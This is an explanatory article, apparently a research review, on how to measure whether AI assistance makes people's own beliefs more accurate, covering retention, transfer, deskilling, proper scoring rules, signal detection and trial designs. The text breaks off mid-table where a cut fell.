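# Measuring whether AI assistance makes people's own beliefs and judgments more accurate

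## What does it mean for AI to improve a person's own judgment?

Researchers study how accurate people's beliefs, decisions and predictions become when they use an AI system such as a chatbot, a tutoring program or a diagnostic aid. This research draws on psychology, education, medicine and the older study of automation in factories and cockpits. Much of the work depends on distinguishing between AI that supplies more accurate answers and AI that leaves a person better able to reach accurate answers alone. Both can produce the same score while the AI is available.

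Suppose Maya sees a post saying that unemployment in her country jumped between November and January because of a new tax. She asks a chatbot whether that is right. It answers that the post is misleading, because unemployment there rises every winter, when farms and building sites let people go, and this winter's rise was no larger than usual. Maya can just copy the verdict, or she can learn the reason behind it, which is that a January figure needs comparing with the January before. A week later, with no chatbot at hand, she reads someone's boast that shop sales leapt between October and December. The verdict on unemployment doesn't help her here, but if she understood the reason, she can see that Christmas shopping may explain the rise.

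### The basic terms

Maya's *assisted accuracy* is how often she is right, or how close her answers are to the truth, while the chatbot is available. Her *unaided accuracy* is the same measure when she works without it. *Retention* is how much of a gain remains after a delay, such as whether she still knows a month later that the unemployment post was misleading. *Transfer* is better performance on new items she never discussed with the AI, such as the post about shop sales. Pan and Bjork (2020), who study human learning, think of retention in weeks, months and years, which is longer than many AI experiments last.

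*Reliance* is the degree to which Maya adopts the chatbot's answer. Her reliance is appropriate when she follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice, so we can't judge a high rate of agreement without knowing how often the chatbot was right. *Persuasion* is a shift in her belief toward whatever position the chatbot argues for, whether or not it is true.

*Dependence* on AI is easy to confuse with *deskilling*, a loss of unaided ability caused by using it. Suppose Maya judges 60 posts in 100 correctly before she ever uses a chatbot, and 85 with one. If the chatbot goes offline and she scores 60 again, she depends on it for the other 25, but her own ability hasn't changed. If she scores 50, while similar people who never used a chatbot still score 60, the likely explanation is deskilling. The comparison is needed because scores drop for other reasons too, such as harder posts. *What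 Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about tools in general, that doing worse after losing a useful one does not by itself show that using it damaged anybody's competence. A study needs to measure the residual effect, which is the difference in later unaided performance between comparable people with different histories of AI use.

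### An experiment close to Maya's case

Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, tested people in nearly this situation. American adults judged claims about politics, health and international affairs, most of which professional fact-checkers had already settled. The researchers randomly split 640 of them into three groups. One group read a verdict, with sources, from an AI fact-checking system called Althea, another explored the evidence with Althea step by step, and the third read unrelated news. Ten days later, the participants judged five of the old claims and five new ones without the AI.

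This is a *randomised trial*. Chance decides who gets the AI, so the groups should differ at the start only by luck, and a large difference afterwards points to the AI as the cause. The news readers are the *control group*, who don't get the AI and show what would have happened without it. The researchers later recruited a separate group of 321 people, who checked the claims themselves with whatever websites and tools they normally used.

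| Group | Right after the session | Old claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Althea's verdict | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Explored evidence with Althea | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| Searched for themselves | 73.2% | not tested | 77.1% |

At first, the verdict readers scored 25 points higher than the control group. To compare such gaps across studies with different tests, researchers convert them to a *standardised effect size*, usually Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores (a measure of their spread). Here d was 1.04, so the average verdict reader scored about one standard deviation above the control group's average. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

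Ten days later, the verdict readers retained about eight points of that lead on the old claims. On the new claims they scored 0.6 points below the control group, so there was no sign of transfer. The published test statistics imply a 95% *confidence interval* from roughly 8 points worse to 7 points better. This is a range around the estimate, calculated so that if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. The data therefore rule out transfer of anything like the original 25 points, but not a small gain or loss. There was also no sign of deskilling, though the median session lasted 14 minutes, which gave people little time to lose a skill.

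The people who searched for themselves did best on new claims, scoring about 16 points higher than the control group. That result is suggestive but weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers did not randomly assign these people alongside the other groups, and only 46% of them came back for the second session, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups, so those who returned may have been better at the task to begin with. The researchers also did not record which tools these participants used, and some may well have asked a chatbot.

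### Performance and learning

Research on learning gives reason to expect a gap between people's scores during help and their scores afterwards. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments on the difference between performance and learning. Performance is what an instructor can observe and measure during practice or just after it, while learning is the relatively permanent change in knowledge or behaviour that supports retention and transfer. People can perform better during practice without learning much, and they can also learn without performing better during practice.

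Learning can happen without any improvement in performance. In a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik, rats explored a maze daily for 17 days. One group found food at the end every time, and another never did. A third group found none until day 11, and until then made as many errors as the rats that were never fed there. Once food appeared, their errors fell almost at once to the level of the regularly fed rats. They had been learning the maze all along, though their behaviour hadn't shown it. People can also keep learning a word list after they can recite all of it, when their score can't rise any further. In a 1929 study by Krueger, people who kept studying past that point remembered more than people who had stopped there, on tests up to 28 days later.

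Good performance can also hide poor learning. Repeating the same thing without breaks usually raises scores during practice, but spacing the practice out usually produces better memory later. Baddeley and Longman found that British postal workers learning a new keyboard task learned the keystrokes more effectively when they spread out their practice. Soderstrom and Bjork report that the training conditions that cause the most errors often teach the most. Learners tend not to notice this because they use their current score to predict what they will remember. Churina and colleagues saw a hint of this. Participants rated the self-searchers' second session 3.5 out of 5, the lowest rating of any session in the study, although that group scored highest in it.

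None of this research involved AI, and it does not show that AI help prevents learning. But it means a high assisted score is poor evidence of whether someone has learned. A chatbot that makes Maya work for the answer might lower her score today and raise it next month, and the only way to find out is to test her then.

### Skills that fade when machines take over

Learning research mostly studies what people gain from practice, but *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what happens when practice stops. It considers industrial plants where automatic systems handle routine control and a human operator monitors them, stepping in when something goes wrong. Manual skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how strongly to act and when, so operators who were once experts may be beginners again by the time they need to step in. Knowledge fades in much the same way, because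 people recall efficiently what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing the results. Yet operators take over when the plant is misbehaving, which requires more skill than usual.

Bainbridge also noticed that some of the harm from automation would be delayed. The automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, who had built up their skills before the machines arrived, and their successors would never have that chance. Likewise, a before-and-after test of experienced doctors can detect deskilling among them, but it can't show whether trainees fail to develop the skill at all.

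The paper is mainly an argument and gives no general rate of skill decay. Some of its proposed remedies are modest, such as letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift or giving them time on a simulator. It also concludes that the most successful automation may require the most spending on human training, because operators of a system that rarely fails get almost no practice at dealing with failure.

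### The case against taking the tool away

A serious objection to testing people without the AI is that if a tool is reliable and always available, the right measure should be how well people do with it. Nobody assesses accountants without their spreadsheets, for example.

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) give the best-known philosophical defence of this idea. They imagine two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. Objecting that Inga's information is inside her head and Otto's is not just assumes the point at issue. If they are right, testing Otto without his notebook is like testing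 Inga without part of her brain. His score will fall, and we will learn little about how well he thinks in ordinary life.

Clark and Chalmers think the demand that real thinking be portable is at bottom a demand for *reliable coupling*, meaning that the resource is generally there when the person needs it. They think a notebook or a calculator can meet that demand. Brains are not always fully available either, for example when a person is asleep or drunk. Clark and Chalmers do concede that the resources people carry in their own bodies are of interest in their own right.

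The objection can also be made on practical grounds, without a theory of what the mind is. Psychologists call handing mental work to something outside the head, like a shopping list or a phone, *cognitive offloading*. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Risko and Gilbert in support of the claim that offloading can reduce unnecessary burden and improve performance. Players of the video game Tetris do it constantly. Turning a falling block with a button takes them about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, compared with about 1,000 to turn it mentally. Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) applies the same outlook to chatbots, arguing that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems that are partly non-biological.

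A chatbot shares only some of the four features that Clark and Chalmers use to argue that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook, he can easily get at the information in it, he automatically endorses what he finds, and the information is there because he endorsed it at some earlier time. Clark and Chalmers considered the fourth feature debatable, and they expected the Internet of 1998 to lack several of the four for most users. A chatbot on a phone now offers easy access, and heavy users consult it constantly, but it fits the other two features badly. Maya had never endorsed the verdict on the unemployment post before, since the chatbot had only just produced it. Automatic endorsement is a bigger problem because it is incompatible with appropriate reliance, since someone who accepts every answer will accept the wrong ones. Otto can safely trust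 his notebook because he judged the information when he wrote it down.

### When a person's own judgment still matters

The clearest case is when the AI may be unavailable. Networks fail, exams and courtrooms restrict devices, and some decisions must be made too quickly to consult an AI. Clark shares part of this worry. New Scientist reports his concern that people who extend their thinking into online services become vulnerable if those services go down, and quotes him as saying that offloading can beget more offloading. Less obviously, the AI is also absent when a person doesn't think to consult it. A chatbot usually answers the questions people ask it, so Maya has to find the shop-sales post suspicious before she thinks to ask about it.

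Unaided judgment also matters when someone has to catch the AI's errors. Churina and colleagues ran ten claims through several tools and found that Perplexity, an AI search service, labeled a viral hoax true, while ChatGPT, Althea and Google's AI search mode all correctly rejected it. A user who saw only Perplexity's answer would have needed some other reason to doubt it. But Bainbridge had already identified a limit to this reply to the objection. If a plant installs a computer because human judgment is not good enough, the person who must approve the computer's decisions has "an impossible task". The problem grows as AI improves. In forecasting, for instance, AI systems have begun to match top human forecasters. In such fields a person may do better to learn when the AI tends to fail than to try to outthink it case by case.

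People must also answer to others for some of their decisions. A doctor who recommends surgery owes the patient reasons, and "the system said so" is a poor one even when the system is right. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues for preserving judgment as a practice for which humans are accountable, and warns that fluent answers can give people the feeling of knowing without the work of judging. The paper bases this on a much more contestable thesis, that language models only continue patterns in text and form no beliefs about the world. The point about accountability doesn't depend on that thesis, since it would apply equally to a doctor who repeated a brilliant colleague's opinion without understanding it.

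The philosopher Catherine Elgin makes an argument that applies even if the AI is always available and always right. According to Churina and colleagues' summary of a 2013 article, she argues that responsible judgment requires people to be the source of their own conclusions, and that receiving correct conclusions from someone else is not enough. This is called *epistemic agency*. On this view, a chatbot that gives Maya a true verdict has judged for her instead of supporting her judgment. Elgin (2025), in *Epistemic Ecology*, develops a related picture in which people are agents rather than onlookers, and the positions they accept are springboards for further improvement. A bare verdict serves this purpose poorly because it gives Maya nothing to correct or extend. The philosopher Gordon, discussing Elgin's work, adds a reason to care about understanding in particular, which is that several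 philosophers credit it primarily to the person's own ability, in a way they don't credit merely knowing a fact. According to New Books Network, Elgin's book also presents thinking for oneself and depending on a community as strengthening each other.

Churina and colleagues based the step-by-step version of Althea partly on Elgin's idea, and one interviewee who tried it said, "I know why I believe this now, not just what the answer is." But in the main experiment, people who used that version did no better on new claims than those who simply read a verdict. This suggests that people's sense, after a single session, that they reached a conclusion themselves is weak evidence that they can reach the next one alone. It doesn't refute Elgin, whose claim is about what responsible judgment is.

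The extended-mind objection still holds for much of everyday life. Assisted accuracy is the right thing to measure when the tool is dependable and nearly always available, mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot, and nobody needs the reasoning. Spelling, currency conversion and finding the way across a city plausibly meet these conditions, and someone who lets those skills fade to save time may be making a good trade-off. Diagnosis, voting and deciding whom to believe meet them less easily, so a study of these tasks that measures only assisted accuracy leaves out part of what people need to know.

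## How is the accuracy of a belief scored?

Churina and colleagues scored people by their share of right answers, which is the simplest measure of accuracy but can badly mislead. In 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would strike a given district over the next 8 or 16 hours. As Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*, 96.6% of them were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

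Finley's forecasts were still useful. He forecast a tornado on 28 of the 51 occasions when one struck, and on only 72 of the 2,752 occasions when none did. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed subtracting the second rate from the first. Finley then scores 0.52, and someone who always says "no tornado" scores zero. Tests of fact-checking can have the same problem. If 90% of the posts are false, Maya can score 90% by calling every post false.

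Counting right answers also ignores confidence. Suppose Maya is 95% sure that a false post is true, and a chatbot lowers her confidence to 55%. Her belief is now much closer to the truth, but she still counts as wrong.

### Scoring probabilities

The usual remedy is to ask people for a probability and score that. The most common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Researchers average it over many questions, and a lower average is better. If Maya gives a post a 70% chance of being true and it is true, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the post is false, she scores 0.49. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

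Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that forecasters couldn't game. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), he complained that forecasters were "hedging" to suit the scoring system instead of saying what they expected. His score removes the incentive. If an event's true chance is *q* and a person reports *p*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

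Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) give the short proof in *Foresight Arena*. The first term is the penalty for reporting a probability other than the true one, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The second term is luck, which no report can change. For an event with a 70% chance, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 adds 0.2² = 0.04, for an expected score of 0.25, which is no better than reporting 0.5 with no knowledge of the event.

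Some reasonable-looking penalties fail this test. If Maya's penalty were the distance between her probability and the outcome, without squaring it, her average penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so she would do best by exaggerating. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if people can expect their best score by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper. The share of right answers is proper but not strictly so, because a person who believes 70% can expect the same score if they report 99%.

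The *logarithmic score* is the other common strictly proper rule. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the person gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, Maya's 70% forecast gets a penalty of 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. As *p* rises, her penalty falls at a rate of 1/*p* if the event happens and rises at a rate of 1/(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. When weighted by the true chances, these effects cancel only at *p* = *q*, so honest reporting again minimizes her expected penalty. For the event with a 70% chance, the expected penalty is 0.61 for reporting 0.7, 0.69 for reporting 0.5 and 0.76 for reporting 0.9.

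The Brier score penalises 0.5 and 0.9 equally here, while the logarithmic score penalises 0.9 more. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that this is unavoidable. The two scores differ most near certainty, because the logarithmic penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens is infinite. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a contest to predict solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a slightly better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193), but an infinite logarithmic score. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the logarithmic rule makes this kind of mistake "an unforgivable sin". However, the Brier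 score barely distinguishes a forecast of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000, a difference that matters a great deal when the event is a reactor accident.

The choice of score should depend on what people will do with their beliefs. A town might sensibly sound its sirens at a 5% chance of a tornado, since a missed tornado does far more harm than a false alarm. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that the share of right answers measures a forecast's value only to users who act at a 50% chance because both errors are equally harmful to them. The Brier score averages a forecast's value evenly over users with every threshold from 0 to 100%, so it is a sensible default when researchers don't know in advance how people will use their beliefs.

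### Calibration and resolution

A single Brier score mixes two abilities. In 1973, Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of the Finley affair, showed how to separate them:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability error − resolution.

To calculate the parts, researchers group forecasts by their stated probability. *Uncertainty* depends only on the questions. It is the overall frequency of the event multiplied by one minus that frequency, so it is highest when the event happens half the time. *Reliability error* measures poor calibration. For each group, researchers square the gap between the stated probability and how often the event happened, then average over all forecasts. *Resolution* measures how well the person separates likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it is zero when the event happens equally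 often in every group.

Suppose Maya judges 100 posts, half of them true. Without AI, she gives 50 of the posts a 90% chance of being true and the rest a 10% chance. The table compares this with two hypothetical ways an AI might help her.

| Maya's judgments | Posts she leans towards | Posts she leans against | Right answers | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
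| Alone | says 90%, 35 of 50 true | says 10%, 15 of 50 true | 70% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| With better calibration only | says 70%, 35 of 50 true | says 30%, 15 of 50 true | 70% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| With better resolution only | says 100%, 40 of 50 true | says 0%, 10 of 50 true | 80% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Uncertainty is 0.25 in every row. When Maya works alone, she has some ability to tell true posts from false ones, but her overconfidence cancels out the benefit, so she scores no better than someone who always says 50%.

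An AI could fix her calibration without knowing anything about the posts, by keeping a record of her past judgments and pointing out that when she says 90%, she is right 70% of the time. Her share of right answers wouldn't change, so a study that counted only right answers would find no benefit. An AI could instead improve her resolution by giving her better verdicts, which she then repeats with complete certainty. Her Brier score would be nearly the same either way, 0.21 with better calibration alone and 0.20 with better resolution alone, but in the second case she is certain and wrong about 20 posts in 100, which makes her logarithmic score infinite. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) similarly argue in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that a forecaster can score well while being overconfident, but anyone weighing a probability against costs needs the probability itself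 to be right.

The same pattern appears in real forecasts. Among 85 rain forecasts in Brier's paper, rain was much more common after high stated probabilities than after low ones, so the forecasters could tell wet periods from dry. But when they put the chance at 80% or more, it rained only about half the time. With so few forecasts, though, these frequencies are partly luck. Researchers also usually have to group nearby probabilities together, which makes the result depend on where they draw the boundaries. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend a method that uses the data to determine the groups.

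### Yes-or-no judgments

In many studies, people judge only whether a post is true or whether a scan shows a tumour. Researchers score these judgments using *signal detection theory*, which measures separately how well people tell the two kinds of case apart and how readily they say yes. *Beyond detection rate* explains the basic model, in which each case produces some amount of evidence. Cases where the correct answer is yes tend to produce more evidence than the others, but the two ranges overlap. People say yes when the evidence passes a cut-off called the *response criterion*. *Discrimination* is the distance between the average evidence from the two kinds of case. Lowering the criterion leads to more yes answers for both kinds but doesn't change that distance.

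The usual measure of discrimination is *d-prime*:

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

A *hit* is a yes to a true case, and a *false alarm* is a yes to a false one. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d-prime of zero means the person can't tell true cases from false ones.

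Suppose that before using an AI, Maya calls 80% of true posts true (hits) and 40% of false posts true (false alarms). Her d-prime is 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09. Afterwards, her hits rise to 90% and her false alarms to 57%, so her d-prime is 1.28 − 0.18 = 1.10. She has become more likely to call any post true, but no better at telling true posts from false ones.

This change can raise or lower her share of right answers, depending on how many of the posts are true. If half are true, her score falls from 70% to 66.5%. If four in five are true, it rises from 76% to about 81%. If all are true, it rises from 80% to 90%. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues raise this problem about a diagnostic study in which every case on the main test was positive.

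Research on misinformation provides a real example of bias in the opposite direction. Bad News is an online game meant to inoculate players against false stories. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five experiments on such inoculation and found a change in response bias but not in discrimination. In one experiment, the original researchers had shown participants three true tweets but left them out of their report, so participants who had become more suspicious of all tweets could appear better at spotting false ones. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes that reanalysis and reports a new experiment with a similar result, in which players became more reluctant to judge tweets true but got little if any better at telling true from false. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, likewise found no evidence of better discrimination with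 Indian headlines.

A change of criterion can still be useful. A doctor who misses too many tumours may do more good by calling for more biopsies, even if she is no better at telling which patients have tumours. But she could have made that change of policy without an AI. D-prime also has the weakness of assuming that the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of case. Peirce's measure doesn't assume this, and for Maya it falls from 0.40 to 0.33. Asking people how confident they are helps with this weakness, because researchers can then trace how hits and false alarms would change together over a range of criteria, instead of relying on a single one.

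### When the answer comes late or never

All these scores require someone to know the answer. For forecasts, that can take weeks or months, and researchers studying whether AI improves people's judgment about the next decade can't wait ten years for their results.

One way to avoid the wait is to ask for forecasts of events whose outcomes are already known. Wang and colleagues asked AI systems 287 questions as if it were 1 July 2026 and let them search only material published before that date. The researchers could then score the answers immediately. This works for an AI whose training ended before the chosen date, but less well for people, who may remember how the events turned out.

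Another way is to use simulated events, whose true chances can be estimated. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 AI models to forecast events in simulated cities, civilisations and epidemics. It typically replayed each simulation 1,000 times from the same starting point to estimate each event's true chance, *q*. It could then score a yes-or-no forecast, *p*, as (*p* − *q*)², which excludes the luck of how the event turned out. A person who correctly gives an event a 70% chance would score 0.09 or 0.49 against the outcome, depending on whether the event happened, but zero against the true chance. However, skill at forecasting a simulated city may not carry over to real events. The models' scores did correlate strongly with their scores on two of three real-world forecasting benchmarks, but this may only show that more capable models do better at both.

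Researchers can also use *reciprocal scoring*, in which people earn more the closer their forecasts come to another group's. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment where this produced forecasts almost as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and more accurate than those from people who were just asked what they thought. However, the participants may have assumed that the skilled forecasters they had to match would be close to the truth. If everyone expects the other group to share a popular mistake, their best strategy is to repeat it.

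For medical images and disputed claims, researchers usually treat expert consensus as the correct answer. This is often the best answer available, but experts make mistakes, and the effect of those mistakes depends on whether the AI makes them too. Suppose the AI and the answer key are each wrong about 10 of 100 yes-or-no cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, the AI will agree with the key on about 82 cases, so the test understates its true accuracy of 90%. If both are wrong about the same 10, the AI scores 100%. A user who corrects all 10 of the AI's errors then scores only 90%, and researchers would wrongly conclude that she should have trusted the AI more.

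The experts' errors may coincide with the AI's because the experts consulted an AI, because the AI learned from their published work, or because some cases mislead everyone. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence of the last cause in *Beyond AI advice*. They combined more than 41,000 human judgments on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes, and looked at cases where one person disagreed with the AI. When the AI was right, a second person who hadn't seen its answer agreed with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, so more often than not they made the AI's mistake without having seen it. A panel of experts may do better than one second opinion, but it isn't safe to assume that its errors are independent of the AI's. Trainees who practise with a biased AI can also go on repeating its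 errors without it, as Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe, and some of them may later write answer keys.

The best protection is to score beliefs against an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as a biopsy result or an official election count. Where no such outcome exists, the experts should judge the cases without AI and before seeing the AI's answers, and researchers should publish how often the experts disagreed. Judging independently keeps the experts from copying the AI directly, but they can still make the same errors as the AI if both rely on the same sources or the case is misleading.

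### Comparing scores on different questions

A Brier score of 0.10 may be excellent or terrible, depending on how often the predicted events happen. A person who always predicts an event's actual frequency will score about 0.02 if it happens 2% of the time and 0.25 if it happens half the time. This difference comes from the uncertainty term, not from skill. So if Maya scores 0.20 on this month's questions and 0.15 on next month's, she may have improved or the questions may have become easier.

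The mix of questions can even change whether a forecaster scores better than a constant forecast of 50%. Lee and colleagues tested 24 models on yes-or-no questions about a simulated strategy game. Nine of the models beat the constant forecast on the full set of 1,100 questions, but all 24 did worse than it on a subset of 750 chosen so that their probabilities were spread evenly across the middle range.

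The problem is worse when people pick their own questions, because they can improve their scores by picking easy ones. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) deals with this by comparing each person's score with the average and spread of everyone's scores on the same question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score that the median of the previous 11 people's forecasts would get. ForecastBench, a public ranking of AI forecasters, adjusts each score by an estimate of the question's difficulty, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). These adjustments help, but the results depend on what each score is compared with. If the other forecasters also start using AI and become more accurate, someone whose forecasts are as good as last year's will appear to get worse.

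Giving the same questions to people with and without the AI is safer, but a study still needs many questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a study needs about 350 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 in Brier score over a prediction market's forecasts. Detecting half that advantage takes about four times as many. Brier scores are also reported on two scales, so it helps to check which one a study uses. The common scale runs from 0 to 1. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2, and *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) still uses that range. A score of 0.21 on the common scale is 0.42 on Brier's.

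### Scoring "I don't know"

If researchers score only the questions each person answered, people can also raise their scores by skipping hard ones. Suppose Maya answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 54 right, while Tom answers all 100 and gets 80 right. Maya scores 90% and Tom scores 80%, yet Tom may have got 54 of the same 60 right, along with 26 of the 40 harder ones that Maya skipped. Wang and colleagues scored their AI models this way, and two of the models had declined to answer some questions, mostly about politics.

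Counting every skipped question as wrong causes the opposite problem, because people have nothing to lose by guessing. A better rule gives one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and a penalty for a wrong answer that depends on how sure people ought to be before they answer. If that threshold is *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*), the same ratio Dimitriadis and colleagues use to weigh a false alarm against a miss. For a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. Someone who is exactly 75% sure then expects 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points from answering, the same as from abstaining, so people should answer only if they are more than 75% sure. Participants need to know the rule in advance for it to affect their choices.

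People who answer with probabilities have little need to abstain, because they can say 50%, or give the event's usual frequency if they know it. Researchers can fill in either number for anyone who skips a question. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* instead fills in the median score of the other forecasters for the days before a person's first forecast. This avoids penalising people who start late, but it credits them with skill they haven't shown.

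There is no equally simple solution for d-prime, which has no place for a third answer. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) asked people whether their teammates were humans or AIs. It reported "not sure" answers separately and left them out of the calculation, so its d-prime covers only the judgments people were willing to make. If access to an AI makes people more willing to answer, they will attempt harder cases, and their d-prime could fall even though they judge every case as well as before. Experiments that allow "I don't know" therefore need to report how often each group used it, along with a score that covers every question.

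## What kind of study can tell learning from dependence?

Even a well-chosen score can't show by itself how an AI has affected someone's ability. Suppose Maya checks posts with a chatbot for a month, then works alone and judges 60 out of 100 correctly. The chatbot may have taught her something, weakened her skills or made no difference. Nobody can know which is true for Maya, because nobody can observe how she would have scored after a month without it. Researchers can find out for groups of people, using a design with five parts: random assignment, a stated comparison condition, an assisted phase, an unaided test on new items, and a repeat of that test after a delay.

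### Building the design

Random assignment is needed because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with some of them able to ask an AI for help, then alone again. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Using the AI may have held them back, but it's just as possible that weaker solvers were more likely to ask.

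Some trials randomise decisions instead of people, so that a doctor sees the AI's advice for some patients and not for others. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows that this biases the results if using the AI changes how people decide, because the "unassisted" decisions then come from people the AI has already influenced. If doctors got worse at working alone, for example, the AI would look more helpful than it is. To measure learning or deskilling, some people need to work without the AI throughout the trial. Only 51 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

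The result then depends on what the comparison group does in the meantime. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a protocol with two comparison groups for testing AI fact-checking tools. One group practises checking claims without AI, and the other spends the same time on something unrelated. In Trattner's hypothetical example, people later score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising alone and 60% after no practice. A study needs both comparison groups to show that the AI users learned something, but no more than they would have learned by practising alone. Researchers can also compare the AI with a simpler aid, as in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), where people without the AI had a panel of tips on solving fractions.

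Researchers need to check that people used the AI during the assisted phase and that it helped them. Otherwise, finding no difference later may only mean that people didn't use the AI or didn't benefit from it. A study of appropriate reliance also has to include some wrong advice, because an AI that is always right gives people no practice at catching mistakes.

The unaided test needs new items because people can answer old ones from memory. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, when the only trial studied trained athletes. The right response is to withhold judgment, but someone who sees the claim again may just remember that. A better test uses a claim with the same flaw on another topic, such as a claim that a reading app helps adults learning a second language, when the only trial studied children.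 To spot the flaw, people need the general rule that a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied. The test should also include claims that the evidence supports, or people could score well by doubting everything.

Trattner's protocol distinguishes three kinds of new claims by their similarity to the practice claims: those that resemble them in both topic and evidence, those in the same field that need a different kind of evidence, and those in another field that call for the same strategy. Researchers also need to say what other help is allowed, because judging a claim with a search engine and judging it from memory are different skills, though both count as working without the AI.

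Finally, a test taken straight after practice may measure only what is still fresh in people's minds. Trattner suggests waiting perhaps 7 to 14 days, and longer for tools that people will use repeatedly at work or in school. But each test is also practice, so an early test can affect the result of a later one. Researchers can check for this by randomly choosing some people in each group to skip the early test.

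### The residual effect and the dependence gap

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues give a formal definition of the quantity this design measures. If *A* is one history of AI use, *B* is another and *t* is the time since they ended, then

residual effect at *t* = *X*(*A*, *t*) − *X*(*B*, *t*),

where *X* is the state the person is in after that history and that delay. *B* doesn't have to be a history without AI. It could be a month with a chatbot that asks people for their own answer before it gives one. The state can include competence, reliance, confidence and acquired biases, so the same history may leave a person better off in one respect and worse off in another. Nobody lives through both histories, so researchers estimate the average difference between randomly assigned groups. They also observe only test scores, which are an imperfect measure of the underlying state.

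Wang and Baiocchi define nearly the same quantity, which they call the *skilling effect*. It compares people who had an AI until a certain time and then lost it with people who never had it, and a negative value suggests deskilling. They propose a trial in which some people always have the AI, some never do, some get it partway through and some lose it partway through, with the switches at different times for different people. In each period after the first, researchers can compare people who have just lost the AI with people who haven't yet had it, which shows when any change in skill begins. This design divides people into many small groups, so it needs more participants.

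According to Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, Anderson and Zaza (2026) propose measuring a different quantity, the gap between a person's score on a task done with AI and their score on a paired task done without it. They propose this to detect what they call *fluent dependence*, where AI-assisted work meets the required standard but the person hasn't developed the ability it seems to show. A large gap, with the assisted score higher, matters to a teacher, for example, because it means that a good essay written with AI is poor evidence of how well the student can write.

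These invented scores show how the gap and the residual effect can differ:

| AI users with the tool | AI users without it | People who never had it | Gap | Residual effect |
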